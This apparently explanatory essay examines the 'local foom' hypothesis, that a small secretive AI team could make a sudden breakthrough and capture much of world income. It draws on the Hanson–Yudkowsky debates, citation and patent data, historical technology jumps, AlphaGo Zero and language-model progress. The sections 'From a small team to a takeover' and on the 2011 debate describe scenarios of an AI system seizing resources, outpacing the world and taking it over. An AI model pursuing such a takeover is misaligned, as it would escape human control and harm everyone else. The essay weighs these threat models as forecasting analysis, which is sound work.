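# The local foom hypothesis: could a small, secretive team make an AI breakthrough that captures a large share of world income?

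## What the claim says and where it came from

The local foom hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive through a sudden advance in a single project that began small, and that the project's team, or the system itself, might then take a large share of world income. AGI is software about as able as people at almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy. A foom is a very fast rise in one AI system's abilities, over hours to months, to a level far above everything else in the world. It is local when it happens inside one project while the rest of the world improves much less.

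Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a long-standing critic of the hypothesis, restated it so that data could count for or against it in a blog post titled "How Different AGI Software?". He starts from past products and software. In principle, one could record each innovation's scope, cost, value and team size, and how much the team shared with others. The joint distribution of these five quantities is how often each combination occurs. Small, secretive teams are common, and valuable or widely useful innovations appear now and then. On Hanson's reading, a small team that shares little hardly ever produces a single innovation that is both enormously valuable and useful almost everywhere.

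If AGI came out of the same distribution, Hanson expected that a great many people in many teams would build it, probably across many firms and with much sharing, and that nobody would be far in front. Believers in local foom have to hold that AGI will differ greatly from this pattern, "perhaps due to being based more on math and basic theory". Hanson did not put the chance at zero, but he thought the scenario had drawn more attention than its importance warranted. He said believers could change his mind by building a formal dataset of software projects and showing that a subset of AI programs had clearly wider and lumpier gains than the rest. Lumpiness here is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. It matters because a team that finds one big lump might jump way ahead of the others, as Hanson argues in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress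 Lumpiness*.

Hanson wrote the post in the spring of 2016, after a debate about AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that played the Go champion Lee Sedol that March. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of the foom scenario, had written on Facebook that the recent progress in Go confirmed his predictions. Hanson argued with him there, then wrote up his own side. Readers commenting on the post were already discussing AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game of the match. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, links to a news report of that loss from 13 March 2016, so the post dates from that month or very close to it.

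### Why Hanson compares AGI to a nation

A firm can benefit from secrecy because it sells only a few products, so a good idea from one closed team can change what those products are worth and put rivals at a disadvantage. A nation that closed its borders to protect its ideas would lose far more than it protected, because it depends on other countries' ideas, tools and goods in thousands of lines of business.

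Single innovations also matter much less at that scale. Suppose a product makes up one thousandth of a nation's output and an invention doubles the product's value. A firm that makes only this product doubles in size, while the nation grows by 0.1%. This is why nations grow much more steadily than firms.

That steadiness could fail if the gains had a common cause. If *n* products have independent yearly gains with the same average and the same spread, the spread of the total gain, relative to its average, is 1/√*n* of the figure for one product. For 10,000 products, that is a hundredth. But if a common cause gives any two gains a correlation of ρ, the relative spread cannot fall below √ρ of the single-product figure, however many products there are. With ρ = 0.25, that minimum is half. An innovation that improved nearly every mental task at once would be such a common cause. So the comparison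 with a nation supports Hanson's conclusion only if AGI's many abilities have many separate sources.

Hanson thinks that AGI must cover almost the entire range of mental work in an economy, which is closer to what a nation does than to what a firm does. AlphaGo played only one game, and it is not unusual for a small team to make a big gain in a single software product. Broader software, such as an operating system full of tools, comes from a much larger team. Any one improvement matters less to the whole, and the developers rely on tools that many other teams also use. Hanson added a commercial example a few weeks later in *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), notes by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy on a talk between him and its staff. Better software gave Google a significant advantage in its own industry, but that advantage was small compared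 with the world economy.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a wide range of abilities must come from many sources. Open Philanthropy's staff found it more plausible that a few insights would let an AI learn very quickly how to improve in many areas than that they would improve it in all those areas directly. The finished system might be very complicated, but its complexity would come from a small set of learning algorithms. Hanson disagreed, mainly because he thinks the human brain consists of many different modules. If he is wrong about that, AGI could have abilities as broad as a nation's and still be developed as a single product.

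### The disputes of 2008 and 2011

By then the argument was eight years old. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated it from June to December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts as a book. The debate continued afterward, and the LessWrong Wiki's index of the same name lists further posts from 2014 and 2017.

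In November 2008 Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were investors in a company called UberTool. Tools help people make other tools, sometimes in a loop where A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. When the loop is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve quickly. By Hanson's count, only three such episodes of mutual improvement in human history did much to change the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool proposes to create the next one in private. It will keep its main improvements to itself, use them to make its own developers more productive, and wait to enter other industries until its costs are low enough to dominate most of them. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

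The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who in 1962 proposed a set of computer tools that would improve each other. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had thought of them. Engelbart never suggested that his team would take over the world, but Hanson thought it had about as good a head start as a team could have. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

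Yudkowsky thought that human brains were a better comparison than human tools. He replied that human brains did take over and Engelbart did not, and he attributed the difference mostly to cumulative advantage and what he called recursivity. Cumulative advantage means that each win makes the next win easier. Recursivity is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for producing more, or a change in the competitor's own design. Engelbart's team built better software but went back to work with the same brains, whereas an AI that improves AI designs changes the thing that does the improving. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

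Supporters of Yudkowsky's side draw on several facts about people, which Hanson lists in his book *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces the passage. Humans can do a great many mental tasks, which suggests that one mechanism can serve them all. Humans beat the other primates although their brains are closely related, which suggests that a modest change in design can have huge effects. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as if the abilities had a shared source. And human reasoning has many biases, which leaves room for a better design. Hanson disputes what each fact implies, but together they make a serious case that the history of software is the wrong guide to AI progress.

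The two men debated in person in June 2011, at a private event of the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions, and Hanson opposed it. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a LessWrong thread with Hanson's own account, gives the audience vote as 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson after it. The vote is no evidence about AI. Twenty people who voted before the debate did not vote after it, far more than the margin in either count, and Hanson himself remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

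The thread summarizes Yudkowsky's case. Suppose that AI progress is gradual and public up to the level of a chimpanzee. A local group then only has to take the step from chimpanzee to human level in secret and before anyone else, and that step could be fairly small if the two kinds of mind are not very different. After that, the group could speed up the mind and copy it. One participant recalls Yudkowsky saying in the recording that a mind on a computer would do 2,500 years of human thinking in eight hours, a speed-up of about 2.7 million times. A group with such a mind would hardly need a long lead in calendar time. Hanson concluded from the debate that one AI team was quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks.

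Hanson and Yudkowsky both expect that machines could one day be far more capable than people. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that he did not find a massive rise in growth rates implausible in principle, even in the near future, but that he thought a single superintelligent AI was very unlikely to cause it. The two also agree on what lets one competitor pull far ahead. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when the first comer can easily seize a prize and defend it. It narrows when information leaks, competitors share standards, or they need one another's inputs. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own, but they disagreed about how much these factors would widen or narrow the gap in AI.

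### From a small team to a takeover

In August 2017, Hanson wrote out a prototype of the scenario to specify what he doubted. It begins with one AI system and a small supporting team, whose resources and abilities are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, or overall design, that greatly improves its performance. Together, the team and the improved system can then quickly find several related innovations, which improve performance further. Hanson also allows for a second route that needs no further discoveries. In this version, the system reaches a natural threshold or an economy of scale, beyond which a larger system has abilities out of all proportion to its size.

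Everyone else, including the other AI teams, improves much less during this short period. By the end of it, the one system is more effective than the rest of the world combined at some key task. Hanson suggests the task might be theft, meaning taking resources from others while preventing them from taking any back, or innovation, meaning making itself better at a wide range of mental tasks with the same resources. Either would let the system increase what it controls until it outweighed the rest of the world economy, in effect taking over the world. This all happens within hours to months. Hanson compares the advantage to the one the first team to build an atomic bomb would have had if it also had the other resources needed to conquer the world with it.

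Hanson defines an "architectural" change here as any discrete change with big consequences. Saying that the team finds an architectural innovation therefore means only that it finds one large advance, which could be a theorem, a training method or a new kind of network.

The *Age of Em* version puts more weight on secrecy. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson says advocates must believe that there is a very powerful, undiscovered set of design innovations, that one team could find it first, and that the team could keep it from others for long enough. He mocks the story by comparing it to a comic-book plot about a super-villain, then gives fifteen arguments against it, most of them about brains, the history of AI and where economic progress comes from.

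Someone can believe in a local foom without believing in repeated self-improvement, in which an AI uses its own abilities to make itself or its successors better. In *Foom & Doom 1*, a much more recent defence of the idea, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a future kind of AI will probably need only 0 to 30 person-years of research and development to go from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence. He expects this to make takeoff extremely sharp and local even without self-improvement. By his comparison, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI development. Byrnes grants that his belief is unusual and wildly different from what has happened with large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. His view, which rests on a kind of AI that does not exist yet, is a clear example of what Hanson calls a departure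 from the usual distribution.

The 2017 scenario ends in a takeover. The 2016 claim is weaker because it requires only that a team capture a big fraction of world income for an important length of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead great enough to let its holder dominate the world. The 2016 claim could be true even if the team's lead fell well short of that.

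### Five conditions, and what would not count

Hanson never put numbers on "big" or "important", so both sides could claim to be right after almost any outcome. The claim can be tested by splitting it into five conditions and setting a threshold for each. The thresholds below are choices, and readers can substitute their own. I have made them fairly generous to the hypothesis.

1. A very large advance. One innovation, or a cluster that the same team finds within a year, carries its system as far as the whole field would otherwise have come in three years. Measuring the advance in years of ordinary progress avoids the problem that a given gain on a test may be trivial in one period and astonishing in another.

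2. Wide generality. Generality is the range of economically useful mental tasks that a single innovation improves. Here the advance should greatly improve performance on tasks that account for at least half of what the world pays for mental work. A program that is superhuman at chip design alone would fail, however much money it made.

3. Reach of a small team. Fewer than 1,000 people make the advance, on a budget of less than 0.01% of world income a year. World income is the total value added in the world in a year, or world GDP, and it now stands well above $100 trillion, so the ceiling is somewhat over $10 billion. Headcount and capital need separate limits because a team of fifty may use computers that cost more than a large factory.

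4. Exclusivity. No other project matches the system at a similar cost for at least a year, whether by independent discovery, theft, hiring or purchase. A shorter lead is enough if the team uses it to stop its rivals from catching up.

5. Conversion into income. The team, its owners or the AI itself receive at least 10% of world income for at least a year. The measure is value added, so money that passes straight through to chip makers and power companies does not count. Ten per cent is more than the output of any country except the United States and China.

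All five conditions must hold for the same innovation and the same team. They are not independent, though. Self-improvement could help meet several at once by turning a moderate advance into a very large one or by extending a lead of weeks into one that nobody can close. A reader who cares about world takeover rather than income can raise the last threshold to half of world income and leave the other four unchanged.

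AI could make the world economy double every month without a local foom, if the growth were spread over many firms that buy from and copy each other. That outcome would be consistent with Hanson's view.

One large AI company could also come to earn a tenth of world income. If it got there with tens of thousands of staff, hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment, and chips, tools and ideas from many other firms, it would fail the third condition and look much more like the industrial giants of the past than like UberTool. A small research group inside such a company is harder to classify. It is fair to count only the capital the group used to make its advance, including its computing time.

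A secret government programme would also be too large to fit the hypothesis. A participant in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* objected that Hanson's arguments do not apply to states, which can start with a large share of the world's research resources and are better at keeping secrets. The objection is sound, and a state with sole control of AGI might dominate the world as thoroughly as any small team could, but that would not contradict what Hanson says about small teams.

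## How large single innovations usually are

The first condition is an advance worth three years of a whole field's ordinary progress. Its base rate, the frequency to expect before looking at AI itself, depends on how lumpy innovation is, meaning how unequal innovations are in size. One measure of lumpiness is the share of total value that comes from the top 1% or 10% of advances. If all advances were equally valuable, these shares would be 1% and 10%.

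Real advances vary greatly in value, and a lognormal distribution often describes them fairly well. This means that the logarithm of an advance's value follows a bell curve. The width of that curve, the log-standard deviation σ, determines how unequal, or lumpy, the advances are. An advance one standard deviation above the median is about three times as valuable as the median advance if σ = 1.14, and more than seven times as valuable if σ = 2.

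The top fraction accounts for Φ(σ − *z*) of the total, where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve and *z* is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the fraction (2.326 for the top 1% and 1.282 for the top 10%). With σ = 1.14, the top 1% account for about 12% of the total and the top 10% for 44%. With σ = 2, the shares are 37% and 76%.

### Hanson's citation test

The value 1.14 comes from research on citations. In *Universality of citation distributions* (2008), Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano divided each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year. The distributions for fields as different as developmental biology and aerospace engineering then fell on nearly the same curve. A lognormal with a variance of 1.3 (σ = 1.14) fitted all the fields together. Cybernetics, the only computer science category in the sample, also had a fitted variance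 of 1.3.

In a March 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed using this regularity to test whether progress in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, is unusually lumpy. He reasoned that bigger advances gain more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have lumpier citations. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should visibly depart from the common curve, even if the lumpiness had begun only five years earlier. He expected no large departure.

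Other papers find roughly the same width, though the curve varies more than the 2008 paper's title suggests. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) gives σ between 1 and 1.2 for journals, fields and institutions, and *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) gives 1.29 for institutions. *The precision of the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and percentiles* (2015) calls the evidence for a single value weak, because the variances fitted in 2008 ran from 1.0 to 1.8. Across that range, the top 1% of papers would receive between 9% and 16% of citations.

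Nobody seems to have published the comparison Hanson asked for, of recent machine-learning papers with papers of the same age from other fields. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports the Gini coefficient of citations for 7.2 million computer science papers. This measure of inequality is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when a single paper gets them all. The coefficient was 0.60 before 2017, the year researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It then rose to a peak of 0.69 and fell slightly.

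For a lognormal distribution, the Gini coefficient is 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1, so this rise corresponds to σ increasing from about 1.19 to 1.44 and the share of the top 1% from about 13% to 19%. The conversion is rough because Lu and colleagues measured the citations in each year rather than the totals that one year's papers eventually collect. Still, it suggests that computer science started out about as lumpy as other fields and became moderately lumpier.

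It is harder to tell whether the advances themselves became larger. Over half of the researchers who changed topic in these data moved into AI, and an influx like that can concentrate citations on a few papers even if no single paper contains a bigger discovery than before. The data also cover computer science as a whole and include no other field for comparison.

Three other studies are relevant to the test, but none can replace it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that citations are more unequal among natural-science papers that use AI than among those that do not, but it left out computer science. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) reports a dispersion of 114 for citations to papers using deep learning and 82 for other papers, but these figures are not relative to each group's average, and groups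 with higher averages usually have a larger spread. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds long tails of highly cited papers in the subfields of AI, but compares the subfields only with one another.

### Do citations measure the size of an advance?

Citations might follow a paper's rank in its field rather than the size of its contribution. If researchers cited the best paper a thousand times and the second-best five hundred, however large the real gap between them, every field would have the same citation distribution whatever its lumpiness. Hanson raised this possibility himself in an addition to his post, but he thought it would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies much between fields. He was less firm a year later in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course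 of AI. He allowed that lumpiness might vary by field "in some more fundamental sense" and still look the same in citations. If so, the citation test cannot detect differences in lumpiness between fields.

The evidence leans mildly against a pure rank effect. In *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) checked 184 fields, using about 750,000 publications from 1999. If the curve were universal, about 10% of each field's papers should be among the most-cited tenth of all papers after rescaling. The share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. It fell outside 9% to 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 fields expected by chance alone. Fields with a high share in 1999 also tended to have a high share in 1994, so the differences are not just noise.

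Waltman and colleagues suggest that scientific impact may really be more concentrated in some fields than in others. But a good part of the variation between fields comes from papers that nobody cites. When those papers were excluded, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

A reader objected on Overcoming Bias that the largest advances may never appear in a journal, because companies keep their most valuable software to themselves. Someone replied in the same thread that people who call recent progress lumpy are relying on published results, which are plentiful enough to test. That answers claims about past progress in AI, but it does little against local foom, since the team in that scenario publishes nothing.

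*Lumpiness*, a wiki page on Hanson's use of the word, makes the simpler objection that a distribution with such a long tail is already lumpy, so the argument for foom might hold even if AI were no lumpier than anything else. Hanson told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. This is fair for the top 1% of papers, which receive 12% of citations, but not for the top 10%, which receive 44%. Whether ordinary lumpiness is enough for a local foom depends on how large the very largest advances are compared with a field's total progress.

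### Patents and the very largest advances

Hanson also remarked that the value of patents might be more relevant than citations, since it is closer to what an innovation is worth. Patent values are much more concentrated than citations. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff (2000) assembled eight datasets on inventions and innovations from firms and universities. The top 10% took between 48% and 93% of the total returns, depending on the dataset. In a sample of 772 German patents whose owners had kept them in force for the full legal term, the top 10% held about 84% of the value. If these distributions were lognormal, σ would be between about 1.2 and 2.8.

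Hanson's statement that most of the value in innovation lies in many small innovations is false for most samples of this kind, if "small" means the bottom 90%. Patent data somewhat overstate the concentration of value because they leave out the many minor improvements that nobody patents, but those improvements would have to be worth a great deal to bring a share of 84% below half.

The statement is much more plausible if "small" means small compared with the whole. If a field makes 1,000 independent advances a year and their values add up, an advance worth three years of progress must be 3,000 times as valuable as the average one. The chance that a given advance is this large is 1 − Φ((ln 3,000 + σ²/2)/σ), and multiplying by 1,000 gives the expected number per year.

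| Log-standard deviation | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% | An advance that only 1 in 1,000 exceeds, as a share of one year's progress | Chance per year of an advance worth three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 (citations) | 12% | 44% | 1.8% | less than 1 in a billion |
| 2 (illustration) | 37% | 76% | 6.5% | about 1 in 3,500 |
| 2.76 (most concentrated invention data) | 67% | 93% | 11% | about 1 in 110 |

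Even when a tenth of the inventions hold 93% of the value, the largest advance of a typical year is worth about a ninth of that year's progress. The first condition requires an advance nearly thirty times as large. Progress can therefore be fairly smooth even when the value of advances is distributed extremely unequally, as long as there are many of them.

The last column is sensitive to how finely one divides progress, though. With 10,000 advances a year instead of 1,000, the chance in the bottom row falls to about 1 in 650. The shape of the far end of the curve matters even more, and data there are scarce. The 2014 study of institutions found that the most-cited papers do not follow the lognormal and seem to follow a power law, in which very large values are far less rare. *Article's Scientific Prestige* (2022) estimates that the chance of exceeding a given number of citations is inversely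 proportional to that number raised to a power between 1.43 and 1.88. If all advances followed such a curve, the chance per year would be between 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 500, instead of less than 1 in a billion. A cluster of related advances by one team would also meet the condition, which would raise all these chances by an unknown amount.

### Sudden jumps in technology

Another approach is to look for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Hanson's example is the series of record locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps are a small part of the total improvement. He told AI Impacts that progress is smoother because it requires many small insights, a point he had already stressed about Engelbart's tools.

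AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from readers, friends and its own searches, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It then picked the ones that seemed likely to contain jumps and had usable data. The resulting set of 38 trends is deliberately skewed towards jumps, so the frequency of jumps in it is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

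The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a trend was rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it reached 100 years. They called it robust if it clearly broke with an established trend, because noisy or sparse records produce apparent jumps by chance.

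AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) counts 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events. On average, such jumps supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 38% in trends that had at least one. Even in a sample chosen for its jumps, most progress came in other ways, which fits Hanson's view.

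The kind of jump matters as much as the number. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, a jump in the height of buildings
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun, which shot about 25 miles into the air in 1918
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
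- the George Washington Bridge
- the first nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missiles
- a ceramic superconductor, in 1987

Several of these set a record in one feature but added little to overall value. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The first Atlantic cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

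The totals show the same pattern. Trends in a single product feature averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other trends. The three measures that came closest to overall value had none. Three measures are too few to prove much, but an advance that meets the first condition has to improve AI systems broadly, so the record for single features is a poor guide to how likely such an advance is.

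Two points support the local foom hypothesis. First, AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years, but the first condition requires only three, so the study would have missed many jumps that were large enough. Second, Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had sharp, lasting changes of pace, either faster or slower, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a team that makes a large advance may also improve faster afterwards, which would make it harder to catch.

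A first base rate of 0.1% to 1% a year seems reasonable. Large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years in each of AI Impacts' trends, and the most concentrated invention data give about 1% a year. Over twenty years, that is a 2% to 18% chance. Someone who trusts the lognormal fit to citations would choose a far lower rate.

### When the last step does all the work

These calculations assume that the values of advances add up. But sometimes a long series of small steps has no visible effect until the last one completes the system. Progress can then jump even if no single insight is large. *Lumpiness* also raises this possibility against Hanson.

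The atomic bomb is the standard example of a large single innovation. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as effective. The bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as effective as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

A nuclear chain reaction has a sharp threshold. A splitting nucleus releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape, so each split leads to less than one further split on average and the reaction dies out. If the average is 0.9, one split leads to ten in total, and if it is 0.99, to a hundred. Once the average exceeds 1, the number of splits grows with every round until the material blows apart. A reader on Overcoming Bias pointed out that none of the many improvements before the first bomb raised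 the maximum yield, which the bomb then raised from zero to 22 kilotons.

Nuclear weapons were a real jump in explosive power per weight, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive effect. Grace considers the cost estimates very uncertain. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars and employed far more than 1,000 people, so it would not count as a small team.

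Thresholds can also hide steady progress that anyone could have followed. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed of ocean liners in 1909, but it could not fly far. Over the next sixteen years, aeroplanes gained speed and range without affecting the Atlantic speed record. When one could fly the whole distance, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The intercontinental missile is similar, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight must be extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace thinks someone who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

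By a rough count, thresholds explain half of the ten events. That count includes the two telegraph cables, because a cable that reaches only nine tenths of the way across the Atlantic can't carry messages.

A threshold can turn a short lead in time into a huge gap in ability. Suppose two teams follow the same path six months apart. If every step helps a little, the first team is always somewhat better, but if only the last step matters, the first team has a working system for six months while the second has none. The second team can still catch up by finishing its remaining steps, without a great discovery.

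Hanson makes an exception for one kind of AI, the whole brain emulation, or em. An em is a computer model copied from a scan of a particular human brain, accurate enough to think and work as that person would. In his Overcoming Bias review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson wrote that he could see "a plausible sudden gain story for ems", because ems that almost work are not very useful. A model that simulates brain cells slightly wrong might produce only noise. Correcting the error could yield a worker with all the skills of the person scanned, because the project would copy human intelligence rather than invent it.

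He does not extend this to other software, which he expects to improve module by module. Much ordinary software is useful long before it is complete. For example, a program that does half of an accountant's tasks already saves the accountant time. If the same is true of AI systems on the way to AGI, the range of 0.1% to 1% a year needs little correction for thresholds. That range would be much too low if AI systems lacked some essential ability until the end of development and were close to worthless without it.

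## Whether AI has advanced in larger jumps than other fields

The range of 0.1% to 1% a year comes from the history of other technologies, but advocates of local foom say AI advances differently. Their best-known example is the game of Go.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 contained two neural networks. One proposed good moves and was first trained on the games of human experts. The other estimated which player was winning. Both guided a tree search, which looks ahead by exploring the most promising sequences of moves.

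Its successor of October 2017, AlphaGo Zero, had a single network and learned without any human games. It started by playing random moves against itself. Before each move, a search used the network's predictions to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search's moves and to predict the winner, so the next search started from better predictions. After three days of training, the program was superhuman, and it needed only four of Google's AI chips to play.

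In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side. Hanson had argued that architecture matters less than accumulated knowledge and components from many specialised firms. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go theory and got better, and it was so simple that it needed few components from anyone else. Yudkowsky was also impressed that, within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human, without improving their own design. He had lost money betting against such fast gains, which were faster than even he had expected.

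Hanson replied that computer science already had many general tools with simple designs and superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Broad software combines many such tools, and the main problem in building it is managing the resulting complexity. He expects the same of AGI. If so, finding one more tool would not put a team far ahead of the rest of the world.

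One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had improved by removing complicated parts, which is not what one would expect from Hanson's account. Another thought AlphaGo Zero was more like the third or fourth case of its kind, since similar networks had already transformed image recognition and Atari game playing.

Hanson also argued that one large event barely changes an estimated distribution of advances, though two in a row would. Suppose jumps like this come once in fifty years in a given field. The chance of at least one in a decade is then 18%, and the chance of two or more is 1.8%. If they come once a decade instead, the chances are 63% and 26%. So one jump favours the lumpier view by a factor of 3.5, and two favour it by a factor of about 15. One jump is therefore some evidence for the lumpier view, but weaker evidence than the factor of 3.5 implies, because people were watching many games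 and tests and then argued about the one that jumped.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress than Yudkowsky does, tried to measure how far AlphaGo Zero jumped ahead of the trend in Go programs during written conversations with Yudkowsky in late 2021. He used Elo ratings, in which a 230-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 79% of games. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. The best version of AlphaGo Zero was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounted to 16 years of progress in five years and put it 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano lowered this estimate to roughly 10 years to account for better hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings.

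Yudkowsky worried that someone could always find a measure in hindsight that makes a surprise look predictable. Christiano answered that his trend came from a graph made in 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

AlphaGo Zero's ten-year jump in Go is more than three times what the first condition requires, but it clearly fails the second condition, wide generality.

### Crowded fields and neglected ones

Christiano thinks the jump was so large because hardly anyone had tried to build a strong Go program. In a small field, one well-funded team can collect years of easy gains at once. When thousands of people are already working on something worth billions, they have usually found the easy gains, and further progress comes in smaller steps. On this account, jumps should shrink as investment grows. He expects any AI that could transform the economy to come from a field even more crowded than language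 modelling was in 2021.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tested the idea on EfficientZero, an academic program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. By an outside estimate, the best comparable DeepMind program would have needed four times as much experience to do as well. Yudkowsky at first thought this might refute Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain did not surprise him much, especially on a test that few people cared about. But he agreed that he should be more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard at the same problem and failed.

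Yudkowsky's better answer was that AGI itself might come from a line of research that few people had put much effort into since a prototype two years earlier. Christiano agreed that his own view depends on this not happening. The AI that Byrnes expects, which would need very little research, would be such a case.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same disagreement about the step from chimpanzees to humans, one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples of a sudden gain. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unmade for a long time. The essay compares this to a firm that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful, and would be unlikely to overlook a simple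 change that made a product ten times better. Yudkowsky conceded that optimizing for generality should change the curve of progress somewhat, but not that it would make the curve smooth.

Christiano's argument seems right about how often jumps happen, but it is weaker as a guarantee against them, because nobody can tell in advance which neglected idea will matter. He himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Language models are a better test of his argument than Go, because investment in them has grown enormously.

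### Where the progress in language models came from

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Another researcher, Whitfill, has argued that correcting for bias in the data might cut the total tenfold, but efficiency would still have doubled every year.

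The 2025 study used ablations to estimate how much each source contributed to this progress. In an ablation, researchers remove one component or replace it with an older version, retrain the system, and measure how much performance drops. They can then express the drop as the extra computing power needed to make up for it. Improvements sometimes gave a smaller combined gain than the product of their separate gains, so a list of individual gains can exaggerate the total.

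Two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer. They also trained smaller models on more text for the same budget, a change called the "Chinchilla" rebalancing after a 2022 DeepMind model.

If these two changes supplied more than half of six years of algorithmic progress, together they were worth more than three years of it, which supports Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas matter most. But the changes came five years apart, and they were worth fewer years of total progress, because language models also improved as companies bought more computing power and data.

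The transformer is also hard to call a jump, because its advantage seems to grow with scale. Suppose, for illustration, that at some small scale it needs half as much computing power as an LSTM to get the same result, and that this advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. The advantage would then be 16-fold at a thousand times the original scale and 128-fold at a million times.

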